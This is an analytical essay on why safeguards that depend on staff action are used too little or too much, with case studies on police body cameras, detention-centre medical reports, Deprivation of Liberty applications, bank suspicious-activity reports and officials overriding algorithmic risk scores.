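The press release figures also imply that most of the increase came in the months between the announcement and the change, when the old rule still applied, so the new wording alone cannot explain it. Officers may have adopted the new practice early, just as custody officers in Sussex seem to have cut back on using appropriate adults before the criteria for them changed. Officers may also have become used to the cameras, or their supervisors may have started paying more attention. Katz and Huff caution against treating their results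 as causal.

There are still good reasons to expect an earlier starting point to help. An officer driving to a call has less to think about than one stepping into an argument, so he is less likely to forget to turn on the camera. He also does not yet know whether he will do anything he would prefer not to record.

The activation rate in Phoenix had reached about 90 per cent by May 2022, Katz said in *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation* (Hahne, 2022). The police chief had said in 2019 that officers who failed to record when required would receive an automatic reprimand that stayed on file for three years (KJZZ, 2019). But supervisors checked compliance by watching one randomly chosen video from each officer every week, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database. A supervisor can see from a video that the officer started recording late,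 but she also needs the log of incidents to find encounters he did not record at all.

Student journalists at Cronkite News found that since 2021 a Phoenix officer had failed to activate a camera in one of every 25 encounters in which police injured or killed someone (*Phoenix police show violent encounters between officers and civilians in edited videos*, 2025). The department found a policy violation in 7 of 348 violent encounters without an activated camera, and its data do not show whether those seven violations concerned the camera. Its policy lets officers depart from the recording rule when they can justify doing so "in the best interest of the Department". Officers in most of these encounters may have had a good reason not to record, but an exception that broad could also have covered many who did not.

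### Workload and conflicting roles

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky explained how public employees can undermine a policy without intending to. Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle properly, vague or conflicting goals, and wide discretion that their managers cannot easily observe. They cope by developing routines that simplify the work and ration their effort. Lipsky argued that these routines become, in practice, the policy the public receives.

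At Brook House, the five-minute examination, the separate appointment for a report and the Part C form all let staff replace a difficult judgement with a manageable task. In Hard's view, staff had also become desensitised, and so accepted some self-harm as normal and managed it with a care plan.

The doctors' two roles also conflicted. They had to treat patients inside the centre and tell the authorities when the centre was making a patient ill. Patients needed treatment every day, but a report was due only if the doctor decided it was. A doctor who took pride in keeping a patient stable could easily see that success as a reason not to file a report.

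Workload explains less than one might expect from Lipsky's account. Staff at Brook House did not tell the Home Office that they lacked time, and sending nine Part C forms about one man probably took at least as long as writing a report.

Police officers also have competing duties. An officer arriving at a call may have to watch a suspect's hands, listen to the radio and calm a witness while remembering to turn on the camera. Officers may also have a good reason not to record. In Phoenix, they could stop recording when they spoke to a child or a victim of sexual assault, provided that they documented the reason. Newell and Greidanus (2018) studied officers' attitudes in two departments in the Pacific Northwest. In *Officer Discretion and the Choice to Record*, they argue that policies should leave some discretion where recording would expose victims, witnesses or informants. They add that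 officers may be less willing to record if the public can easily obtain the footage.

### Telling motive from habit

If officers avoid recording to protect themselves, recordings should be missing more often from encounters that could get them into trouble. If they forget or have not formed the habit, the gaps should be spread more evenly across encounters and shrink with practice.

Lawrence, McClure and colleagues (2019), in *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras*, followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, during their first six months with cameras. The average activation rate rose from 3 to 54 per cent. Habit explains this rise better than motive does, because officers had as much to hide in the sixth month as in the first. But individual officers' averages ranged from 0 to 72 per cent, and forgetting does not easily explain why an officer never recorded anything. He may have objected to the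 camera, or never learned to use it, since departments typically imposed no official consequences for failing to record.

Officers in Anaheim were most likely to record violent crimes. Those in Phoenix recorded about 75 per cent of violent and property incidents but only 60 per cent of stops and other calls. This counts against the idea that officers mainly avoided recording dangerous encounters, where they were more likely to use force. They may still have acted out of self-interest, because footage can help an officer who faced a violent suspect but can only hurt one who made a questionable traffic stop.

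Two other findings from Phoenix suggest that habit and local culture affected camera use. Officers who had volunteered to wear a camera were no more likely to switch it on than those who had been ordered to, so dislike of the cameras was probably not the main obstacle. Rates also differed between precincts, perhaps because officers copied the people they worked with. *An Officer-Level Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates* (2024) found that 149 officers' activation rates ranged from 0 to 88 per cent of calls, an even wider range than in Anaheim, and had few links with their personal characteristics or performance. Some officers' rates rose at first and then fell, as they might if nobody was checking.

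A stronger test of motive would check whether officers who usually record failed to do so in the incidents that later led to complaints. Single cases rarely establish motive. In March 2022 a Phoenix officer shot and killed a homeless man who was driving away in the officer's patrol car. The officer's camera had reportedly fallen off just beforehand. A lawyer for the man's family told Cronkite News that he believed the officer would have acted differently had he known he was being filmed. The lawyer's claim is about the effect of having no camera, and is not evidence that the officer removed it.

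Automatic activation could help to show why footage is missing. If a camera started whenever an officer drew a weapon, forgetting to turn it on would no longer matter, and any remaining gaps would come from faults or deliberate interference. *Activate Compliance*, a study of a ten-month pilot, discusses this option because relations with the public can suffer when people suspect that officers leave cameras off on purpose. Phoenix police said in 2019 that they had not yet used the feature.

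Doctors at the removal centres often used one part of Rule 35, so ignorance of the rule cannot fully explain why they rarely used the others. Of the 538 reports that the Home Office received from all centres between April and June 2022, 517 concerned torture, 11 concerned harm to health and 10 concerned suicidal intentions. A torture report describes what somebody else did to the patient in the past, whereas the other two kinds imply that he is not safe where the doctor is treating him. A doctor with divided loyalties would therefore find those two harder to write. But habit would produce the same pattern, because staff were used to following another procedure for anyone who seemed suicidal.

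Doctors used Part C forms to tell the Home Office about vulnerable detainees, which is evidence that they were not deliberately trying to keep these people in detention. The Brook House Inquiry considered poor training a key cause of the failures. That was probably true in 2017, but poor training explains the failures in 2025 less convincingly, because staff had been trained by then.

There is better evidence of motive within the Home Office. The Brook House Inquiry recounts that inspectors had found a widespread tendency there to regard claims of vulnerability as a misuse of the process. The chief inspector of borders and immigration wrote in his *Third annual inspection of 'Adults at risk in immigration detention'* that little had changed, and he found limited evidence that detainees were abusing Rule 35. The Home Office told The Independent that it was disappointed by his claims and took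 detainees' welfare extremely seriously. Officials who believed many of the reports they received were spurious had little reason to ask doctors why they were not writing more.

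## When referrals surge: backlogs and defensive reporting

Staff can activate a safeguard far more often without protecting many more people. Care homes and hospitals in England made about 13,700 applications under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in 2013–14 and 364,900 in 2024–25. Councils could not assess them all, so a long backlog built up. Banks can also overload investigators with reports of suspected money laundering.

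### How a care home applies

The safeguards are for adults who lack the mental capacity to agree to their care and whom a care home or hospital is confining. They came into force in 2009, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK over an autistic man whom a hospital had kept in against his carers' wishes. NHS Digital's *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards* (2016) sets out the process:

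1. The home or hospital sends the council an application form. If it needs to confine the person at once, it can grant itself an urgent authorisation and apply at the same time.
2. The council appoints at least two assessors, one of them a doctor. They have 21 days, or 7 if there is an urgent authorisation.
3. The assessors check that the person is an adult, lacks capacity and has a mental disorder. They also check that no advance refusal, attorney or court-appointed deputy stands in the way, that the Mental Health Act does not apply instead, and that confinement is necessary, proportionate and in the person's best interests.
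4. If all six conditions are met, the council authorises the confinement for up to a year. The person gets a representative and can challenge the decision.

The person benefits mainly because someone from outside the home asks whether the restrictions are needed. Nobody asks unless the home applies.

### Low use before 2014

In March 2014 a House of Lords committee concluded that homes and hospitals often did not apply. Its specialist adviser, Bartlett (2014), summarised the findings in *Good Act, Poor Implementation*: use was minimal overall and very uneven between regions, and the staff who had to start the process neither understood it nor felt it was theirs. He added that carers were unlikely to be enthusiastic about something they saw as the answer to a technical legal problem.

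The committee reported that thousands of people, "if not tens of thousands", were being confined without legal protection, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards must be replaced, says key report*. This estimate came from witnesses, and nobody had counted eligible residents. The government had originally expected 21,000 applications a year, according to SCIE, a social care charity. In 2013–14 there were 13,700, about 7,300 fewer than expected, which fits the lower end of the witnesses' estimate. But the forecast was not a count of eligible residents either, so the real shortfall could have been larger.

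### A wider and clearer test

Six days after the committee reported, the Supreme Court decided *Cheshire West*, a case about three adults living in fairly ordinary homes. The majority held that people who lack capacity are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and are not free to leave. It made no difference whether they were content, how normal the home was, or why staff restricted them.

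This "acid test" covered many more people and was much easier to apply, because a manager no longer had to judge whether a resident minded living behind a locked door. Applications rose tenfold in a year, to 137,540, according to HSCIC's *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (England), Annual Report 2014-15*.

Lord Hardie, who had chaired the committee, told the Lords that the ruling confirmed what its witnesses had said (Hansard, 2015). It confirmed this only in part, because the tenfold rise includes both people whom staff had missed under the old understanding of the law and people who did not qualify until the Court widened the test.

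Most of the new applications were warranted. Councils granted 83 per cent of those they completed in 2014–15, up from 59 per cent the year before, according to Community Care's *40 per cent of 2014-15 Dols applications not signed off*. The North East had 389 applications per 100,000 adults, while no other region had more than 150, and it also had the highest share granted, at 93 per cent. If homes there had been applying indiscriminately, councils would probably have refused more applications.

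The same ruling had much less effect where applying was harder. People in supported living are outside the scheme, so councils must ask a court to authorise their confinement. Directors of social services predicted about 18,000 such applications in 2014–15, up from about 150. The increase "failed to materialise", according to Community Care's *Councils’ failure to make court applications leaving ‘widespread unlawful deprivations of liberty’*. Social workers estimated that each case took two to four days to prepare. Care homes could fill in a form and leave the assessment to the council, but councils applying to court had to do most of the work themselves.

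### The queue

| Year | Applications received | Completed | Not completed at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 13,700 | 13,040 | – |
| 2014–15 | 137,540 | 62,645 | – |
| 2015–16 | 195,840 | 105,055 | 101,740 |
| 2023–24 | 332,000 | 323,870 | 123,790 |
| 2024–25 | 364,900 | 353,935 | 118,850 |

The figures from 2015–16 onwards come mainly from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025*. Councils now complete nearly as many applications as they receive, but the completed total includes applications closed without any assessment. In 2024–25 councils closed 178,140 this way, just over half of the total. Some of those people had probably died, moved or gone home before an assessor was free. Councils fully assessed 159,665, or 45 per cent.

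Completed applications took an average of 126 days, down from 144 the year before. Councils met the 21-day limit for only 21 per cent of standard applications (those without an urgent authorisation). While it waits for a decision, a care home may have to choose between confining a resident unlawfully and letting her leave when it isn't safe.

Councils have tried to adapt by prioritising the most urgent applications and by authorising confinement for longer, so that renewals are less frequent. Some cope much better than others. In Wales, which has the same scheme, Blaenau Gwent and Caerphilly completed more than 90 per cent of standard assessments on time in the year to March 2026, compared with an average of 37 per cent across councils, according to Nation.Cymru's *Care delays left people unlawfully deprived of their liberty in Wales*. In Merthyr Tydfil, 74 per cent of that year's applications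 still had no assessor when the year ended. Inspectors concluded that delays were leaving many people in Wales unlawfully deprived of their liberty.

### The Supreme Court changes its mind

On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. The case concerned a proposed code of practice in Northern Ireland, but the new test applies across the UK. Assessors must now look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, and how normal the setting is. No single factor is decisive. Someone who lacks the legal capacity to choose where to live can still validly consent to confinement if she understands her situation well enough to show whether she is happy with it. If there is serious doubt, assessors must not infer consent.

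Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives behind a keypad door under constant watch. She calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. She was clearly deprived of her liberty under the old test but may not be now, and somebody has to judge whether her contentment amounts to consent.

The new test should bring fewer people into the scheme, but it is harder for staff to apply. In guidance issued that month, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care expected authorisations to fall significantly in the long run but told staff to keep referring doubtful cases. Mondaq's *DoLS Changes 2026*, a guide for care providers, advises them to apply if in doubt, because they are unlikely to be criticised for a referral.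 This is defensive reporting, in which staff refer a case to protect themselves from blame, whether or not they think it qualifies. The advice is sensible for each home, but if every home follows it, the Court's narrower test may shorten the queue much less than expected.

Early court decisions suggest the same. In July 2026 a judge found that a young woman with a learning disability was "clearly" deprived of her liberty in supported living, partly because she was under supervision and could not leave alone. In *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a review of the first cases, the law firm Weightmans notes how closely this resembles the old acid test and asks whether the fall in cases will be smaller than expected. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England* (2026) was published in November but covers the year to March 2026, before the ruling, so it cannot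 answer this.

The scheme's planned replacement, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, was enacted in 2019 but is not in force. Ministers promised a consultation on it for the first half of 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Consultation on Liberty Protection Safeguards to be launched by Government next year* (2025). After the June ruling, BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies in the UK* (2026) still described the consultation only as expected that year.

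### Banks that cry wolf

Banks must send the authorities a suspicious activity report when they think a customer may be laundering money. The economist Előd Takáts modelled how this can go wrong in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). His argument runs as follows:

1. A bank knows its customers better than the government does, but monitoring them is expensive. It will do so only if it risks a fine for laundering that it fails to report.
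2. The bank can see how suspicious a transaction looks, but it cannot prove this to anyone afterwards. If an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering, the bank may be fined even if it had looked innocent.
3. Filing a report is cheap. As fines rise, the bank therefore reports transactions it finds less and less suspicious.
4. Investigators use the reports to choose their targets. The more weak reports they receive, the less any one report tells them.
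5. If fines are high enough, the bank reports everything, and investigators know no more about whom to pursue than if it had reported nothing.

Suppose a bank sees 200 transactions with a 20 per cent chance of being laundering and 4,000 with a 2 per cent chance. A moderate fine makes it report only the first group, which contains about 40 real cases. A heavier fine makes it report both groups, which contain about 120. If investigators can examine only 200 reports and cannot tell strong ones from weak ones, they find about 40 cases under the moderate fine and about 6 under the heavier one.

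Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. Under the threshold model of hospital calls, a fee would make false alarms more costly for the bank, so it would need stronger evidence before reporting. But if fines were too low, the bank would stop monitoring.

For evidence, he pointed to the United States, where fines had risen and banks were filing more reports while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This fits the model but does not prove it, because American rules and law enforcement priorities also changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and prosecutions are a rough measure of how useful reports are. Weak reports can also be useful in a way the model leaves out, since investigators can search old ones for the name of someone they already suspect.

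Unlike Takáts's reports, the care home applications that councils fully assessed in 2024–25 were very rarely false alarms under the criteria of the time. Councils granted 97.5 per cent of them. They may have chosen stronger cases to assess, but the main problem was that the criteria covered more people than assessors could see. Fining homes less, or charging them to apply, would have shortened the queue largely by leaving out people who were entitled to an assessment.

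### Twice the referrals, the same assessors

Suppose a council can assess 100 people a month and should see each of them within a month. It receives 100 referrals, of which 40 are serious, meaning that an assessor would get the person's restrictions reduced or ended. Referrals then double, but only 20 of the extra 100 are serious.

| Situation | Referrals a month | Serious cases | Serious cases assessed in time |
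|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| After, choosing whom to assess at random | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| After, in order of arrival, from the second month | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| After, picking out every serious case from the form | 200 | 60 | 60 |

If the extra referrals had included 40 more serious cases, random selection would still have reached 40 serious cases in time. Taking people in order of arrival does worst here, even though it seems fairest, because the assessors spend all their time from the second month on people whose assessments are already late. A real queue would not grow without limit, since some people die or go home while they wait, but the council should not count those cases as successes.

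In the last row, the council protects more people than before without hiring anyone. It can do this only if the forms contain enough detail to identify the serious cases. A home that applies mainly to protect itself has little reason to provide that detail, and it may be least willing to let an outsider examine the residents it restricts most.

### Whether delay discourages referrals

The figures for care homes show no sign that staff stop referring people when answers take a long time. Applications in England rose by 9.8 per cent in 2024–25, although those completed the year before had taken an average of 144 days. In Wales, applications to councils rose by 5 per cent in a year when the share of standard assessments completed on time fell from 43 to 37 per cent. But these are totals, so an ageing population or more renewals could hide some reluctance among individual staff.

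The police in Sussex seem to have reacted differently, since officers there recorded a need for appropriate adults much less often once the force stopped keeping them on hand. This may be because calling an appropriate adult holds up an interview by the custody officer's own colleagues, which gives the officer a reason not to call. A care home has very little reason not to apply, because it carries on much as before once it has sent its form, and can point to the council if anyone asks why nobody has assessed the resident.

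## Overriding an algorithm's recommendation

In many public services, an algorithm scores each case or recommends what to do, and an official may override the recommendation. The override is a safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes that staff must activate, because the recommendation usually stands if the official does nothing.

Since August 2016, call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a statistical tool when deciding whether to send an investigator. The worker takes a report and reads the county's records on the family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that the tool turns these records into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that, within two years, the child will enter foster care or somebody will report the family again. If the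 foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", but the worker can still close the case if a supervisor approves.

A case is eligible for an override when the recommendation is wrong. A nurse can check a pulse against the criteria for an emergency call, but an official who sees a score of 19 has no similar criteria for judging whether the score is wrong. Researchers therefore seldom know the use rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that officials override. They usually report the override rate instead, which is the share of *all* recommendations that officials override.

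### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Finally, she must be able to stop the system, which matters more for AI agents that act on their own than for a tool that only produces a score. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

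High-risk uses include police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services. The duties were due to apply to such uses from August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

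Article 14 requires that officials be able to override a recommendation, but it does not specify how often they should, or require evidence that they do so in the right cases. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from these systems until two people have separately confirmed it, so the default is that no action is taken.

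### How often officials override

Published override rates range from under 1 per cent to more than half.

Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014, and the profile determined what help a person could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the profiles the computer assigned. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers, who could raise the automatic risk level but not lower it, kept it in 95 per cent of cases.

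The most detailed recent figures come from Sweden, where an algorithm predicts whether a newly unemployed person will find work within six months without help. It recommends that they either search alone or join a support programme. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases.

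*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that workers in Allegheny County investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled "mandatory", and that they and their supervisors overrode the label in the other 34 per cent.

| System | Recommendations counted | Override rate | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Profiles assigned after the 2014 launch | under 1% | The government abolished it in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis |
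| VioGén, Spain | Police risk assessments, reported in 2022 | about 5%, all upwards | A second version replaced it in 2025 |
| Swedish employment service | 130,705 decisions about people who became unemployed in 2022 | 13.5% | The service updated the algorithm in April 2023 because it performed poorly |
| Allegheny County hotline | Cases labelled "mandatory", August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% | A second version replaced it in November 2018 |

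These rates are not directly comparable. The Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk cases, for example, while the Swedish one covers every recommendation.

A single override rate can also hide large differences between types of recommendation. In a US city where bail judges receive an algorithm's advice, they overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The Swedish figures imply a similar split. The algorithm would have assigned about 91 per cent of people to search alone, but caseworkers assigned only 87.4 per cent to do so. Given these shares and the overall override rate of 13.5 per cent, caseworkers must have overridden roughly 9 per cent of recommendations to search alone and 55 per cent of recommendations for a programme.

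The second Swedish figure may be too high, because the employment service did not record caseworkers' decisions directly. Rambjer generally inferred them from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker sent someone to a programme but the person never started, the case could therefore count as an override.

Other overrides never appear in the figures. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate a risk score for each defendant and must justify a formal override to the court in writing. Many admitted that they also influenced the score. One input is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer thought that informal work should count even if the person paid no tax on it. An officer who enters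 "employed" for such a defendant may get the recommendation he wanted without a formal override. Swedish caseworkers could also update a person's details and run the algorithm again. They may have been correcting errors, but either way the new recommendation would match their decision.

### What a 5 per cent override rate can mean

A low override rate does not establish that officials are rubber-stamping an algorithm's recommendations. Critics often draw that conclusion, and they may be right, but the rate does not show which recommendations were overridden. If a tool gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations right and an official overrides 50, the official may have corrected all of the tool's errors or none of them.

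| Which recommendations she overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| The 50 wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 905 |
| 50 right ones | 0 | 50 | 900 |

The override rate is 5 per cent in each of the last three rows, but the use rates are 100, 5 and 0 per cent. An official who overrides at random does more harm than one who never looks at the cases. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of them correct a mistake.

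Errors are often not equally serious. A Spanish police officer who wrongly raises a woman's risk level uses up police time, but wrongly leaving it low may leave her in danger. It could be worth making many unnecessary increases to get one that was needed. The 5 per cent override rate in VioGén could therefore reflect good judgement or very little judgement, depending on how often the system was wrong and which women's risk levels the officers raised.

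### Scores that a software fault got wrong

To find out whether officials override the right cases, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. Deliberately showing child-welfare workers false scores would be unethical, but a software fault in Allegheny County caused them to see some. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the scores left out parts of some families' histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

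Workers still investigated 57 per cent of the cases labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with that label. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong label than a right one.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The findings supported these choices, as investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, workers were about as likely to investigate a child who should have had the "mandatory" label as one who had it.

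The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They had heard the call and could look up the same records as the tool, without the false zeros, so they may have formed their own view and given the score little weight. But they did not ignore the tool altogether. They investigated 58 per cent of cases that deserved the "mandatory" label before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards. In a follow-up using the same data, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also report that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments.

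De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well partly because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Staff who have always worked with a score may not develop the same skill. The errors were also unusually easy to correct because the right information was in the county's database. When a tool works as designed but predicts badly, an official has no correct record to look up.

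### Bail judges and job-centre caseworkers

Bail judges have to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendation predicted this better than the algorithm did.

A judge who releases more defendants will see more of them get into trouble, however well she chooses, so the fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the same number. If she releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. But she detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows what they would have done if released.

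Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from other judges' cases. The court assigned cases roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extended the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below that score. They repeated this for many scores, which gave them an algorithmic benchmark for each judge's release rate.

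Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so nobody could have told the two groups apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent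 crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Rambjer applied the same method in Sweden, measuring how many of the people whom caseworkers left to search alone had found full-time work within six months. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at picking people who could manage without help. On average, the employment rate among the people caseworkers picked was 1.3 percentage points lower than among those the algorithm would have picked. This is a poor result for the caseworkers because the algorithm was itself weak, classifying 68 per cent of people correctly when random guessing would have been right for 57 per cent.

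Unlike most of the judges, most Swedish caseworkers (71 per cent) did better than chance. On average they beat random assignment by half a percentage point, according to Rambjer's table of results. She writes in the text that they did worse by the same amount, but the table fits her other figures.

The Swedish caseworkers may also have overridden the algorithm to give places to people they thought would benefit more. This would be a reasonable aim, since a programme does not necessarily help the people at highest risk of unemployment the most. But Rambjer found that overall employment was lower among the clients of caseworkers who overrode more often. These caseworkers also reduced what she regards as the algorithm's bias towards offering programmes to immigrants, by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Employment fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

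In Allegheny County, by contrast, pursuing other goals seems to have had a benefit. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with workers making the decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the tool automatically. Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, but interviews showed that workers were aiming at different outcomes. Whether the narrower gap is an improvement depends on how many of the extra investigations would have found a child at risk.

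The findings about hotline workers and judges therefore conflict less than they seem to. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers with a broken tool, using the repaired score as the standard, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working tool, using what defendants went on to do. People may be good at catching gross errors in a tool's data and still do worse than the tool when its data are right.

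### Caseworkers discussing a score

Override rates also don't show what officials think a score means. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports of child abuse to investigate. For a random subset of these reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care.

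The score changed the team's decision only twice. Both times the team had decided not to investigate, saw a high score (16 and 20) and reconsidered. Otherwise, caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their judgment and dismissed middling ones as useless. When a score contradicted their judgment, they explained why it must be wrong, saying that the tool gave too much weight to old cases or to alcohol, or that it could not account for what was in the new report. One team took no further action on a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

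Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool did not use the new report. But caseworkers never questioned scores that matched their own judgment, although those scores had the same weaknesses. If the team and the tool made the same mistake, the score would only have made the team more confident in it.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and they take this as further evidence that the scores had little influence. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the decisions and scores both reflected risk well, they should have tended to match even if nobody had looked at the scores. The sample may have been too small to show a link, or the new reports and the families' histories may have indicated different levels of risk. The study also covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were filming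 them.

A larger experiment with a similar tool in another Colorado county had more encouraging results. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, so that caseworkers could see scores for only some families. Caseworkers could choose whether to consult the scores, and according to their notes they did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores were available. A broader index of harm was also lower, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

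Caseworkers achieved this without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that with the score, they did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. They made better decisions partly by not following the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that caseworkers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

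The two counties may have differed partly because their teams saw the score at different points. In Douglas County, the team looked at the score after making an initial decision, and then mostly defended that decision. In the larger experiment, the team saw the score after the allegation was read out and before deliberating. Deciding first protects a team from simply accepting the score, but may also make the score easier to dismiss.

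### Automation bias, time and blame

Automation bias can lead an official to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission). Researchers first studied this bias mostly in aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis. The opposite tendency is "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are. Douglas County's caseworkers were closer to aversion than to automation bias, although they did not object to the tool in principle.

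According to research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people rely too much on automated advice when a task is complex or time is short. The hotline workers had time to look through a family's records for themselves. Panoptykon describes clerks at the Polish job centres who had little time, worried about their supervisors' reaction and believed the computer was objective.

The threshold model of hospital calls also applies to blame. If a mistaken override and following a mistaken recommendation do equal harm to the public, an official should override when the recommendation is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. But suppose a mistaken override harms her three times as much as following a mistaken recommendation, because she signed the justification for the override but can blame the tool if she follows it. Her own threshold is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent, so she would follow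 some recommendations that she thought were probably wrong.

Agencies often add to this imbalance by requiring officials to give reasons only when they disagree with the algorithm. In Sweden, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give job-search assistance that the algorithm advised against, and had to record a reason for withholding assistance that it recommended. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval only to close a case the algorithm had labeled "mandatory". They still overrode a third of these labels, so an approval requirement does not always deter overrides.

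Having to give a reason may improve overrides. Some Swedish caseworkers who withheld job-search assistance wrote that the person was likely to find work anyway. The employment rate among these jobseekers was 6.8 percentage points higher than the 55.6 per cent expected under random assignment. Rambjer suggests the requirement may have made caseworkers more careful. But only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, and they may have been better than average at predicting who would find work. Their meetings were also often longer, which gave them more information.

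Accountability can also reduce automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automated advice when they expected to answer for their decisions. This should help most when officials have to explain following a recommendation as well as overriding it, because having to explain only overrides gives them a reason to follow the tool.

### Whether oversight makes a flawed tool look safe

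In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that such policies can do harm, because a government can answer criticism of a bad tool by pointing to the official who has the final say. The tool then looks safer than it is, and the official takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

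He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. A duty like Article 14 would not be enough by itself, because an overseer whose company gave her every power it lists might still override the algorithm at random.

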